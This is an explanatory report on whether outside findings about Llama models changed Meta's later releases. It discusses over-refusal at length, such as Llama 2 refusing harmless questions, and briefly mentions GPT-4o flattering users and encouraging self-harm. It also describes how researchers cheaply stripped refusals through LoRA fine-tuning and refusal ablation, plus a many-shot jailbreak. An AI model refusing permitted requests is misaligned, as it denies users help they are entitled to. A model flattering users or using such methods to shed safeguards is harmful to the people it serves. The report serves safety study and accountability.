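# Whether outside safety findings on open-weight models changed developers' later releases

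## What did developers say outside scrutiny would do, and what would show that it did?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its weights. Meta, the owner of Facebook, publishes the weights of its Llama models, as the French company Mistral does for many of its models and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did for gpt-oss in 2025. Outsiders can test such a model in ways that a hosted service does not allow, by retraining it, reading the numbers it computes as it runs, and repeating an attack thousands of times without having their account closed. Developers have argued that this scrutiny makes AI safer because they can fix the flaws that outsiders find. The evidence for whether they did so is in the models they released afterwards, the documents they published with those models and the filters they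 offered alongside them.

### Weights, refusals and filters

Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to store what a model learns. To answer a question, a computer runs the user's text through a long series of calculations with these numbers and produces the reply a fragment at a time. Anyone who has the weights file has the working model and needs no further contact with the company that made it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that "open source" properly refers to published source code, but Meta has long used the term for its open-weight releases too.

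Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the two stages in which developers build a model. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In post-training, the developer tunes it to follow instructions and behave as people prefer. Refusal training is part of post-training. People write requests that a model should decline, along with good answers to them, and training adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely. Raters then compare pairs of the model's replies, a second model learns to predict which reply the raters would favour, and further training makes the first model more likely to give replies that the second scores highly.

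A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else it does, not in a list of banned topics or a separate component. This explains two flaws that outsiders have repeatedly reported. The tendency can spread too far, so that the model declines harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. It can also be undone. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, can shift the weights back towards compliance, and outsiders soon showed that they could remove Llama 2's refusals cheaply. Another method is refusal ablation, popularly called abliteration. Researchers look for a pattern in the model's internal activity that largely determines whether it refuses, known as a refusal direction, and edit the weights so that the pattern no longer has its effect. CBS News found more than 8,000 models by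 searching for "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

A developer can also add a companion safeguard, a separate model or program that inspects what goes into the main model or what comes out of it. The best-known example is Llama Guard, which Willison describes as a version of the smallest Llama 2 fine-tuned to spot toxic content in inputs or outputs. A company that runs a chatbot can block whatever the safeguard flags, but someone who runs the downloaded weights at home can leave the safeguard out.

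A model card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, tests, risks and limits. OpenAI calls its longer version a system card. The card that appears beside Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is typical. It gives the model's sizes, training data and scores, including results on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text about groups of people. The pre-trained versions did so in 21 to 26 percent of their outputs, and the versions tuned for chat almost never did. The chat models' scores apply to the models as Meta released them and don't show how a copy will behave after someone has fine-tuned it.

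Meta also cannot recall such a copy. When the first LLaMA leaked in early 2023, the company sent take-down orders to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to OpenUK's *Meta and Microsoft Unveil the Next Generation of ‘Llama’* (2023). Such orders can remove copies from a website, but not the ones people have already saved. Under the Llama 2 licence, Meta may end the agreement with a user who breaches it, and that user must then delete the model, but Meta first has to know who the user is. The licence does not let Meta recall a model because a flaw has been found, and it does not require users to move to a newer version.

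### What developers promised

Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, free for research and most commercial use. In its launch announcement, Meta (2023) gave safety as one reason for openness. It said developers and researchers would stress-test the models and solve problems as a community. It also said that by watching how others used the models, "our own teams can learn from them, improve those tools, and fix vulnerabilities."

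That is two claims. The first is that a community will find and solve problems, which it may do with or without Meta. The second is that Meta's own staff will learn from outsiders and fix things, which is easier to check because the fixes should appear in later releases. In the model card, Meta went a little further and said that it would release future versions of the tuned models "as we improve model safety with community feedback." Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source*, contrasted Meta's reasoning with the view of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had predicted that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise.

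Three years later OpenAI joined Meta in making the opposite case. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was considering action against such models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July 2026 a group of companies published an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. PPC Land reported that the number had risen to 77 by 27 July, which explains why many news reports say "more than 70 companies". Microsoft put it above 270 on 3 August. The signatories include Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

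The letter's signatories argued that open models allow vulnerabilities to be "discovered and remediated across many teams" and that a broad community can examine the models, develop safeguards and improve them over time. They also conceded that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They named no flaw that outsiders had found and a developer had then fixed. Their claim is also easier to satisfy than Meta's 2023 claim, because "many teams" could include anyone, even a university group that builds a filter for somebody else's model. The later releases of Meta, Mistral and OpenAI therefore directly test what Meta promised in 2023 but only partly test the letter's claim.

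Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He did not want a ban, but he thought it "at least as likely" that open weights would make defence harder. For example, he feared that capable models might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to organise. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Scrutiny after release is a different remedy, and it works only if findings lead to changes.

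### Three tests, and why timing is not enough

Suppose outsiders publicly report a flaw in an open-weight model and the developer releases a new model a year later. Three questions help establish whether the finding affected the new model.

1. Does the developer, in a later document, name the finding or the flaw it exposed?
2. Did something specific change afterwards, in the model, its documentation or the safeguards released with it?
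3. Does the same kind of test give a different result on the later release?

A change is an acknowledged response if the developer's own document links it to the finding or the flaw. It is only a matching change if it came after the finding and fits it, but no developer document makes that link. Public discussion of a flaw doesn't always coincide with a reduction in it. A developer may discuss a flaw at length and ship it again in the next model, or the flaw may shrink without anyone mentioning it.

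Timing alone is weak evidence that an outside finding changed a later release. For example, Meta disclosed in the Llama 2 model card, on the day of release, that it had tested the model only in English. If a researcher had then shown that the model's refusals failed in other languages, and Meta had tested its next model in several of them, that sequence would not establish that the researcher prompted the change. Meta already knew it hadn't tested other languages, and it may have planned to do so before the researcher started work.

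In-house testing is thus one rival explanation, and a serious one for Meta. In its launch announcement, Meta described adversarial testing by its own staff and by third parties it had commissioned, and said it planned updated models based on those efforts. In the model card, it attributed future versions to community feedback. Both may be true, but a reader cannot tell from the next model alone which source of criticism shaped it.

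Developers also face pressure from customers. Businesses that build on a model complain when it refuses harmless requests, so the developer has a commercial reason to reduce over-refusal whether or not an academic has measured it. Laws and the threat of laws can similarly affect documentation, since a company that expects regulators to ask about dangerous uses has reason to test for them and publish the results. Some flaws may also fade as models improve generally, because a model that understands language better will be better at telling a question about killing a computer process from one about killing a person.

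Customer demand and general progress are poor explanations if a developer adopts the outsiders' own test set, or repairs the exact weakness they described and little else. A broad improvement across every safety measure fits all the explanations equally well. A search for citations will miss some influence, because a developer's staff may act on a paper without citing it. They may also cite a paper without acting on it. Repeating the paper's test guards against that, provided the test includes more than the published prompts, since a developer can train a model to refuse those prompts without changing how it responds to close variants.

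### How a software flaw gets fixed, and what weights lack

Ordinary software has an established process for reporting and fixing flaws, and Meta has followed it for code that accompanies its models. Llama Stack, Meta's open-source framework for building applications on Llama, is a program separate from the model weights. In September 2024 the security company Oligo found that an attacker could send a Llama Stack server a crafted message and make it run the attacker's commands. According to the timeline in Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050*, Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September. Meta made a first assessment the next day and released version 0.0.41 with a fix on 10 October.

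Meta then issued a public entry for the flaw in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared catalogue that assigns a number to each known software flaw. The copy in CIRCL's *CVE-2024-50050 (GCVE-0-2024-50050)* (2024) has a publication date of 23 October, a day earlier than the date in Oligo's timeline. The entry identifies the cause as Llama Stack's use of pickle, a Python data format that can carry executable instructions, for messages between its parts. Meta had replaced pickle with JSON, a plain data format. The entry also links to Meta's advisory.

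Users still had to update. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting llama-stack package* (2024) lists every version below 0.0.41 as vulnerable and advises upgrading. Three months later, the Belgian government's cybersecurity agency was still urging people to do so. Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Warning* (2025) dates Meta's fix to January 2025, but this must be a mistake, because the catalogue entry had already described the change in October. In September 2025, GitLab's *CVE-2025-55178* (2025) listed another flaw in Llama Stack that could let attackers run code, and users again had to upgrade, this time to version 0.2.20.

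On all three questions, the 2024 case is about as strong as any case could be. Meta described the flaw in its own catalogue entry, though without crediting Oligo there, and replaced the faulty component. The program now expects JSON, so a malicious pickle message no longer works. The rival explanations also look weak, because Meta shipped the fix eleven days after the report and removed exactly the weakness Oligo had described.

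Reporting is the only part of the usual disclosure process that works unchanged for a flaw in downloaded weights. The Llama 2 card lists a GitHub page for problems with the model, a form for bad outputs and an address for security concerns. Reports may go unanswered, however. The security company Mindgard told Moonshot that it had bypassed the safeguards of one of the Kimi models through conversation, and it had received no reply by the time CBS News published its account.

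A model is harder to patch than code. Meta's engineers could find the lines that used pickle and rewrite them, but a bad tendency in a model is spread over a great many numbers, so the developer usually has to train the model further. That produces new weights, which need fresh testing because the model's other behaviour may also have changed. Further training can fix over-refusal, but fixing removable refusals would require tamper-resistant weights, meaning that an attacker would have to work much harder to undo the safeguard by altering them.

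Notices are also much less effective for model weights. Snyk can flag a vulnerable copy of Llama Stack because its version number is below 0.0.41. But people who download weights fine-tune them, combine them with other models and publish the results under new names, which don't show whether a model descends from a version with a known flaw.

The comparison fails entirely when it comes to updates. People who ran a Llama Stack server wanted the fix because the flaw exposed their own machines to strangers, but someone who has stripped a model of its refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them. Honest users can switch to a better model if they hear of one, but Meta cannot push it to them, and the old weights will run for as long as anyone keeps the file. Meta calls Llama 2 a "static model" in its model card. The newest entries for one chat version in Protect AI's *meta-llama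 / Llama-2-7b-chat-hf*, the latest from September 2025, are edits to the readme file, links and configuration, and none is labelled as new weights. Meta could correct the model itself only by releasing another one, which users could choose not to download.

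## Which flaws found in Llama 2 did Llama 3 and Llama 4 correct?

In the months after Llama 2's release, some outside researchers showed that anyone with the weights could remove the model's refusals for less than $200. Others showed that the chat model refused harmless questions, such as where to buy a can of Coke. Meta had the chance to correct both flaws in several later releases: the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, an expanded set called Llama 3.1 that July, versions 3.2 and 3.3 later that year, and Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta acknowledged the over-refusal while Llama 2 was still its newest model, and it trained Llama 3 to reduce the problem. But outsiders could remove Llama 3's refusals at least as cheaply, and Meta's published safety tests for Llama 3 focused on attacks through prompts.

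### Removing refusals for under $200

Meta put a lot of work into Llama 2's refusals. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper it published with the models, reports that the chat versions gave unsafe replies about as often as rival models, or less often. The paper also warns that Meta's testing could not cover every scenario, and it advises developers to do their own safety testing before deploying a product. Meta's *AI Safety Policies for Safety Summit* lists false premises, appeals to authority and misspellings among the attacks the company explored. These attacks all rely on how a prompt is worded and leave the model's weights unchanged.

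In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the refusal training of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model by changing its weights. This cost less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Three of the same researchers, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), tried the approach on larger models in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*. They removed the refusals from all three sizes of Llama 2 chat model, up to 70 billion parameters, with one graphics processor and again for less than $200. With GPT-4's help, they compiled 783 harmful requests in seven categories of misuse. The largest model refused 744 of them before fine-tuning and five after. A person also read the fine-tuned model's replies, which guards against the mistakes of a program that only searches for stock refusal phrases.

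The alteration did not lower the model's scores on the two ability tests that the researchers ran. Its score went from 0.62 to 0.63 on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible continuation of a passage. The researchers also tried a simple prompt trick on the unaltered models, which still refused between 35 and 55 percent of requests on another test set. Access to the weights therefore helped an attacker much more than a clever prompt did.

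Refusals could also weaken without anyone intending it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and gave them to the smallest Llama 2 chat model. GPT-4 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. The share of replies scoring 5 rose from 0.3 percent for the released model to about 80 percent after fine-tuning on at most a hundred harmful examples.

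Qi and colleagues then fine-tuned fresh copies on three popular collections of ordinary, harmless training examples, using Meta's recommended settings. The share of worst scores rose from 0–0.6 percent to 12–19 percent. This matters to honest users because Meta's guide to Llama 2 encouraged them to fine-tune the model for their own products. A company that fine-tuned Llama 2 to tutor schoolchildren could give them a less safe model while assuming that Meta's refusals still worked.

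### Why a little training is enough

Refusal training did not erase the knowledge Llama 2 had gained in pre-training, so the model could still produce the answers it had been trained to withhold. Fine-tuning only has to make the model more likely to answer again, without teaching it the subject.

The effect also spreads well beyond the subjects in the training examples, because all the examples teach the model to do what the user asks. Lermen and colleagues did not train their largest model on any copyright requests. When they added 103 of these to the test, the model still refused fewer than 2 percent of all the test requests. Qi and colleagues found the same kind of spread and concluded that refusal training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

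Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the method that Lermen and colleagues used, also helps preserve the model's ability. It freezes the original weights, which hold the model's knowledge, and trains a small set of new weights whose output is added to theirs. Training costs the attacker less because the new weights are only a small fraction as numerous as the originals. Companies routinely use LoRA to adapt models to legitimate work, so a developer cannot block it without making an open-weight model less useful.

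Harmless examples can have a similar but weaker effect. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget some of its refusal training as it learns new material, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with earlier training for caution. They tested a partial remedy on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by mixing examples of refusals into the harmless data. The share of answers receiving the worst score fell from 31.8 percent to around 20 percent, still above the 5.5 percent measured before any fine-tuning. A developer could build this remedy into the training software it recommends, which would help careless users, but a determined attacker could leave the refusals out.

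### The same weakness in Llama 3

In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) repeated the Llama 2 experiments on the first Llama 3 models. Volkov worked at Palisade Research, as did two of the researchers behind the earlier experiments. Using standard fine-tuning methods, he removed the refusals from the 8-billion-parameter model in five minutes for less than 50 cents, and from the 70-billion-parameter model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Both models scored almost as well as before on multiple-choice tests of ability.

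The $200 figure for removing Llama 2's refusals and the $2.50 figure for Llama 3's cover different expenses. Lermen and colleagues' budget covered producing training examples as well as renting a processor. Volkov reused examples from the earlier projects and reported only the price of processor time. He also used faster training software, and he attributed the time saved to better methods. His result shows that Llama 3's refusals were still cheap to remove, but it does not establish that they were weaker than Llama 2's.

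Volkov measured success with HarmBench, a public collection of 510 harmful prompts, rather than the 783 requests that Lermen and colleagues had used. He acknowledged that the measure counts attempts to answer, so a model could score well with nonsense. Neither point offers much reassurance about Llama 3. Volkov noted that someone had published a high-quality version of the 70-billion-parameter model without refusals 20 days after its release, so anyone could download that version instead of removing the refusals themselves.

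A year later, in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how much more dangerous models became without their refusals. They worked at FAR.AI, a research organisation that had no part in the earlier experiments. They tested five Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, including versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. They removed the refusals by fine-tuning and, on all but the largest model, also by refusal ablation.

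A refusal can hide what a model knows, so the researchers measured knowledge and willingness separately. For knowledge, they used multiple-choice questions on biology that stand in for expertise in biological weapons. They looked at which of the four answers the model rated most likely, and so got a result even from a model that would have refused to reply. For willingness, they asked 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and counted how often the model complied. They then multiplied the two:

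effective dangerous capability = share of knowledge questions answered correctly × share of dangerous requests answered

The safety gap is the difference in this product between the stripped model and the one Meta released. Most of the released models complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, while stripped models complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the refusals hardly changed the models' knowledge, which rose with size from about 55 percent correct for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest.

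A hypothetical example shows why the gap grows with ability. If the smallest and largest models both comply with 5 percent of dangerous requests as released, and with 90 percent once their refusals are removed, the smallest model's score rises from about 0.03 to 0.50 and the largest model's from about 0.04 to 0.77. A tester who looked only at the released versions would find almost no difference between them, even though removing the refusals raises the larger model's score far more. A developer that makes each generation more knowledgeable, but protects it with refusals that are just as easy to remove, therefore releases a more dangerous model each time while its usual safety scores stay flat.

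The numbers are only a rough guide. A model that knew nothing could get a quarter of the questions right by guessing, so the product makes the weakest models look more capable than they are. Answering multiple-choice questions is also far easier than guiding someone through an attack, and Dombrowski and colleagues describe their product as a proxy. They also found that fine-tuned models scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower on open-ended trivia questions, a drop that the earlier tests had missed. The drop was smaller in larger models, and refusal ablation didn't cause it.

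### What Meta tested instead

In both Llama 2 papers, the Palisade researchers asked developers to weigh the risks of fine-tuning before releasing a model's weights. Meta could have done this without inventing tamper-resistant weights, by fine-tuning away its own model's safety training, testing what the resulting model would do, and publishing the results.

Meta described its safety work on Llama 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published in the same month as Volkov's paper and about nine months after the first experiments on Llama 2. Its red team, the staff who attack a model to find its weaknesses, "focused on prompt-level attacks" because Meta thought these were closer to real-world use. The team tried role play, hypothetical scenarios, requests that escalated over a long conversation, and mixtures of several languages. It also tried to misuse the search engines and other tools that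 the model could use. None of the attacks Meta listed involved changing the model's weights.

That choice suits a company running a customer-service chatbot, whose users can only type messages, but not a person who has downloaded the weights, as everyone who obtains Llama 3 from Meta has.

Meta also tested whether Llama 3 would help people do serious harm. In one study, 62 Meta employees volunteered to attempt a hacking challenge using only the internet, then a similar one using both the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. In another, pairs of people spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others using Llama 3 and a set of research tools, and specialists scored their plans. Meta found no significant benefit from the model in either study and judged that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing chemical or biological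 attacks.

This could be a good reason to tolerate removable refusals. If a model adds little to what an attacker can already find online, removing its refusals adds little too. But a study can test this only if the model answers participants' questions. If it refuses, they get no help, and the study would underestimate how much the model could help without its refusals. Meta did not describe removing refusals before either study, and Dombrowski and colleagues believed that Meta had left its safeguards in place during such tests.

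Dombrowski and colleagues also criticised Meta's April 2025 announcement of Llama 4, which they said reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but gave neither methods nor results. This criticism applies less to Llama 3, for which Meta explained its method at length and summarised the outcome of the weapons study, though it did not publish the scores. If they read the announcement correctly, Meta disclosed less about these risks when it launched the newer model. Neither they nor Volkov tried to remove Llama 4's refusals, so their results cannot show whether doing so had become any harder.

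In the limitations section of the Llama 3 paper, Meta warned that malicious developers might find new ways around the model's safeguards. The warning is broad enough to include fine-tuning but does not mention it. Meta advised developers to add companion safeguards such as Llama Guard. In the safety results, the red-team report and the limitations, Meta did not discuss the experiments on Llama 2, report how Llama 3 behaved after fine-tuning, or describe any attempt to make its refusals harder to remove. Volkov's and Dombrowski's teams then found the same weakness in the finished models.

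Meta credited outside research when it trained Llama 3 to resist an attack that uses long prompts. Anil and colleagues had shown in 2024 that an attacker could fill a prompt with a made-up conversation in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, and that the model would then tend to answer the next one too. Meta cited their paper and trained Llama 3 on examples of safe replies to such prompts. It then ran its own test, based on their design, and reported that it had effectively neutralised the attack, even with 256 made-up exchanges.

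Meta also corrected the English-only testing of Llama 2, a limitation it had disclosed itself. For Llama 3 it reported results in eight languages and found that a model trained to be safe in English did not reliably stay safe in the others.

### The questions Llama 2 refused to answer

Complaints that Llama 2 refused too many requests began almost immediately. *Llama We Doing This Again?*, a commentary on the launch, mocked Meta's claim that the model wrongly refused only 0.05 percent of requests and called the figure plainly false. A rate that low is possible if almost all the test questions are ordinary, but it is weak evidence of how often the model wrongly refuses questions that contain an alarming word.

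*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), first published in August 2023, tests models on those questions. It has 250 safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten groups. One group uses words with two meanings, as in the question about a can of Coke. Others use figures of speech, such as killing time, or put violence in a harmless setting, such as a video game. The test also has 200 unsafe prompts, mostly made by slightly changing the safe ones, so that "kill a Python process" became a request about killing a person. A model can't do well on both sets by refusing everything or by answering everything.

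Three of the authors labelled the replies by hand, with two labels for each prompt, and agreed in about 96 percent of cases for Llama 2. They counted a reply as a partial refusal if the model both declined and answered, for example by condemning the killing of time and then suggesting ways to pass it at an airport. They tested Llama 2's largest chat model with and without Meta's original system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the software places before the user's words. Röttger and colleagues reported these results, with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison:

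| Model | Safe prompts fully refused | Safe prompts partly refused | Unsafe prompts fully refused | Unsafe prompts partly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B without system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 2% |

With its original instructions, Llama 2 failed to give a straightforward answer to nearly 60 percent of the harmless questions. It did worst on questions that mentioned violence in a safe setting, fully refusing 24 of 25. When asked how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, it identified the question as being about a game but still refused. GPT-4 was almost as strict with unsafe prompts but refused far fewer safe ones, so a high rate of over-refusal was not necessary for safety.

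Röttger and colleagues blamed what they called lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacted to particular words regardless of context. If "killing" nearly always appeared in harmful requests during refusal training, the model might learn to refuse any request containing the word. They could not check this because Meta had not published the training data. To address the problem, they suggested training on pairs of similar requests, one safe and one unsafe.

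Meta's first response, which required no training, was to stop including the original system prompt by default. When it announced the change, Meta said that it had received feedback from the community and wanted to reduce false refusals, which it attributed partly to overly broad instructions to be cautious. The XSTest paper, by Röttger and colleagues, says that Meta acted in response to the paper's first version "and other criticism". Meta did not name XSTest, so the claim that the paper influenced the change rests on the paper's own account.

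The change worked fairly well, cutting full refusals of safe prompts from 38 to 14 percent while the model still refused every unsafe prompt at least in part. It is the best evidence in Llama 2's history that Meta kept its promise to learn from outsiders. It was also unusually easy to make, because Meta only had to change the text and code that accompanied the model. The weights stayed the same, so the model kept some of the tendency to refuse safe prompts that it had learned in refusal training. Without the system prompt, Llama 2 would explain how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, but it still declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

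### Over-refusal in Llama 3 and Llama 4

To reduce that tendency, Meta changed how it trained Llama 3. It kept the basic method it had used for Llama 2, which mixed examples of helpful and safe replies, and added borderline requests to teach the model to distinguish dangerous questions from those that only look dangerous. In the Llama 3 paper, Meta reported a false refusal rate alongside the violation rate, which measures how often a model gives an unsafe reply, and explained that a model that always refuses would be perfectly safe but useless.

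Meta used borderline requests again in a later stage of training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse replies. It tried different proportions of harmful, borderline and ordinary requests to find a good balance. It also wrote guidelines for the tone of refusals and rewrote older training examples to fit them. Small models needed a larger share of safety examples than larger ones did, and Meta found it harder to keep both kinds of error low in them.

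This is close to the remedy Röttger and colleagues had proposed. Meta also tied the borderline examples to false refusals, so it acknowledged the flaw and made a specific change to address it. But it could have arrived at this remedy on its own. The launch commentary shows that Meta was already publishing a false refusal rate in July 2023, before XSTest appeared. Showing a model examples from both sides of a line is also an obvious way to teach it where the line is. Meta knew the work of one XSTest author, Bertie Vidgen, since it took the hazard categories for Llama Guard 3 from a paper he led. Meta's staff are therefore more likely to have seen XSTest, but this doesn't show that they acted on it.

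Meta would have provided stronger evidence if it had run XSTest on both Llama 2 and Llama 3. Readers could then have seen the effect of the new training and would have had good reason to credit the researchers. Meta instead published results from internal benchmarks, which it conceded nobody outside the company could reproduce, and compared Llama 3 with competitors' systems rather than with Llama 2. On these tests, the 405-billion-parameter model on its own gave unsafe replies much less often than a rival open model, but it wrongly refused harmless requests more often.

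The problem had not disappeared by Llama 3.2. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) gives an example of the 1-billion-parameter version refusing a harmless XSTest prompt. This is only one prompt, tested on the smallest model in the family, where Meta's own findings suggest the problem would be worst. It doesn't show whether the rate fell from Llama 2's 14 percent, or by how much. Measuring that would require running all 250 safe prompts on both generations and labeling the replies in the same way.

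For Llama 4, Meta seems to have turned to the system prompt again. According to an unofficial copy of its guidance, posted online as *Suggested System Prompt*, a good system prompt can reduce false refusals and preachy language. The suggested prompt tells the model to be companionable and to notice when a user only wants to chat. If the copy is accurate, Meta, which had deleted instructions that made Llama 2 too cautious, was now supplying instructions to make Llama 4 less cautious. It would also mean that Meta still expected some businesses to need help with over-refusal two years after XSTest, though the copy gives no measurements.

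Meta probably kept working on this flaw mainly because of commercial demand. Its stated reasons, helpfulness and user experience, point that way. Researchers gave Meta a clear diagnosis and a way to measure progress, but the company had enough reason to act without them.

Meta had much less commercial reason to make refusals hard to remove. People who remove them on purpose do not want the flaw fixed, and honest businesses value the freedom to fine-tune that makes removal possible. But Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, which harms those same businesses. That gave Meta a commercial reason to fix this part of the problem, but the damage is easy to miss. A company may never learn that its fine-tuned model would now answer a harmful question, whereas a customer notices at once when a chatbot refuses a harmless one.

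A developer can reduce over-refusal by teaching a model to tell safe requests from unsafe ones, or by making it refuse less of everything, including dangerous requests. Dombrowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, complied with far more dangerous requests than the other Llama 3 models did, even before they removed its safeguards. They did not measure how often it refused harmless requests, so their result doesn't show that Meta had reduced over-refusal by making the model refuse less of everything. Testing for this in Llama 3.3 or Llama 4 would require XSTest's unsafe prompts as well as its safe ones.

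## Was Llama Guard an answer to removable refusals?

Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, about two months after outside researchers showed how cheaply they could remove Llama 2's refusals. Meta did not present it as a response to those fine-tuning experiments. Llama Guard is a separate model, so fine-tuning Llama 2 does not alter it, and a business could use it to catch harmful replies after the main model's refusals had weakened. But it works only if someone runs it, and a person who has removed a model's refusals on purpose has no reason to.

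### How Llama Guard works

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to label conversations instead of taking part in them. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe the prompt an application sends it in *Llama Guard*. The prompt starts with the task, which is to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's replies. It then gives a numbered list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what is and isn't acceptable in each, followed by the conversation and the answer format. Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories violated.

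The choice of task matters because a harmless question can get a harmful reply. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which counts as criminal planning.

An application that checks both sides of a conversation works like this:

1. The application sends the user's message to Llama Guard before the main model sees it.
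2. If the label is "unsafe", the application can stop there and show the user a standard message.
3. If the label is "safe", the main model writes a reply.
4. The application sends the conversation back to Llama Guard with the reply added, and shows the reply only if the label is "safe".

Llama Guard flags harmful text but does not block it. Mozilla.ai's *Llama Guard* page documents connecting software that marks a conversation as invalid if Llama Guard's output contains the word "unsafe". The business that runs the application must then decide what to do, such as hide the reply or alert a member of staff. It can also set its own cut-off for the probability that Llama Guard gives to the word "unsafe". A lower cut-off catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

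Businesses can check only the user's input or only the model's output. *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta's documentation for the newest version, explains that checking the input stops unsafe content early, whereas checking only the output gives the main model a chance to answer a bad request safely. For example, someone who asks about self-harm might get a kind reply with a helpline number, which an input filter could have prevented. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced unsafe replies more than output filtering did, but it also led to more refusals overall.

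To train the first version of Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took opening prompts from a public Anthropic collection and had one of Meta's Llama models write replies. Meta's red team labelled the resulting 13,997 prompts and replies, and the researchers used three quarters of them for training. They sometimes deleted the violated category from the list of categories given to the model and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to judge a conversation by the list it received, so a business can remove categories that don't suit it. For example, a shop that sells hunting rifles could remove the one on guns.

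### Who the filter protects

Meta made its case for tools like Llama Guard in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Many applications combine a model with other software, so a developer can add protection around the model and adjust it to the use. Meta called this a supplement to the model's own refusals. According to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), Meta's materials for Llama 4 again advise developers to deploy the model within a larger system that has guardrails. The argument is sound for operators who want a safe application, but Meta also gives the weights to people who want an unsafe one.

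In a hosted service, the operator runs both the model and the filter on its own servers, so users can't switch the filter off and can get past it only by finding a message that it mislabels. The operator can also correct mistakes for everyone at once. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version.

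An honest business that runs its own copy of Llama can get much of the same protection if it installs the filter and keeps it up to date. Llama Guard comes closest to answering the findings on Llama 2 in this case, because it could still flag unsafe replies from a model that a company had accidentally weakened by fine-tuning, the problem Qi and colleagues had described. Inan and colleagues measured how well Llama Guard labelled existing collections of text. They did not test how many harmful replies would still reach users if it filtered the output of a fine-tuned Llama 2.

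The business also has to pay to run a second model on every message. Meta has tried to lower that cost by offering a compressed copy of Llama Guard 3 that is about 40 percent smaller and, according to Microsoft's *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page, a version based on a model with 1 billion parameters.

A person who downloads the weights to misuse them can leave Llama Guard out, so its release in December 2023 would not have changed how freely Lermen and colleagues' fine-tuned Llama 2 answered. Casper and colleagues think filters are valuable additions to an open-weight release, but leave them out of their list of safeguards that address the particular risks of open weights because filters are "trivial for users with access to the model to disable".

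Anyone can download Llama Guard's weights, too. Inan and colleagues warned that it might produce unsafe text if someone used it as a chatbot, because Meta had not trained it to refuse requests in that role. Outside contractors who attacked it before release found no risks beyond those of the untuned Llama 2 model that Meta had built it from.

### Why Meta said it built Llama Guard

Meta announced Llama Guard on 7 December 2023 as part of Purple Llama, a project that offers developers free safety tools and tests. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta said it wanted to build trust and "level the playing field" so that smaller developers could follow the same safety practices. It linked the cybersecurity tests released at the same time to commitments on responsible AI that the White House had announced. For Llama Guard, it pointed to its Llama 2 guide, which already recommended checking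 all of the model's inputs and outputs.

Axios' *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023) similarly described the purpose as helping developers make their systems harder for bad actors to manipulate. This purpose concerns people who attack someone else's application, not those who alter their own copy of a model.

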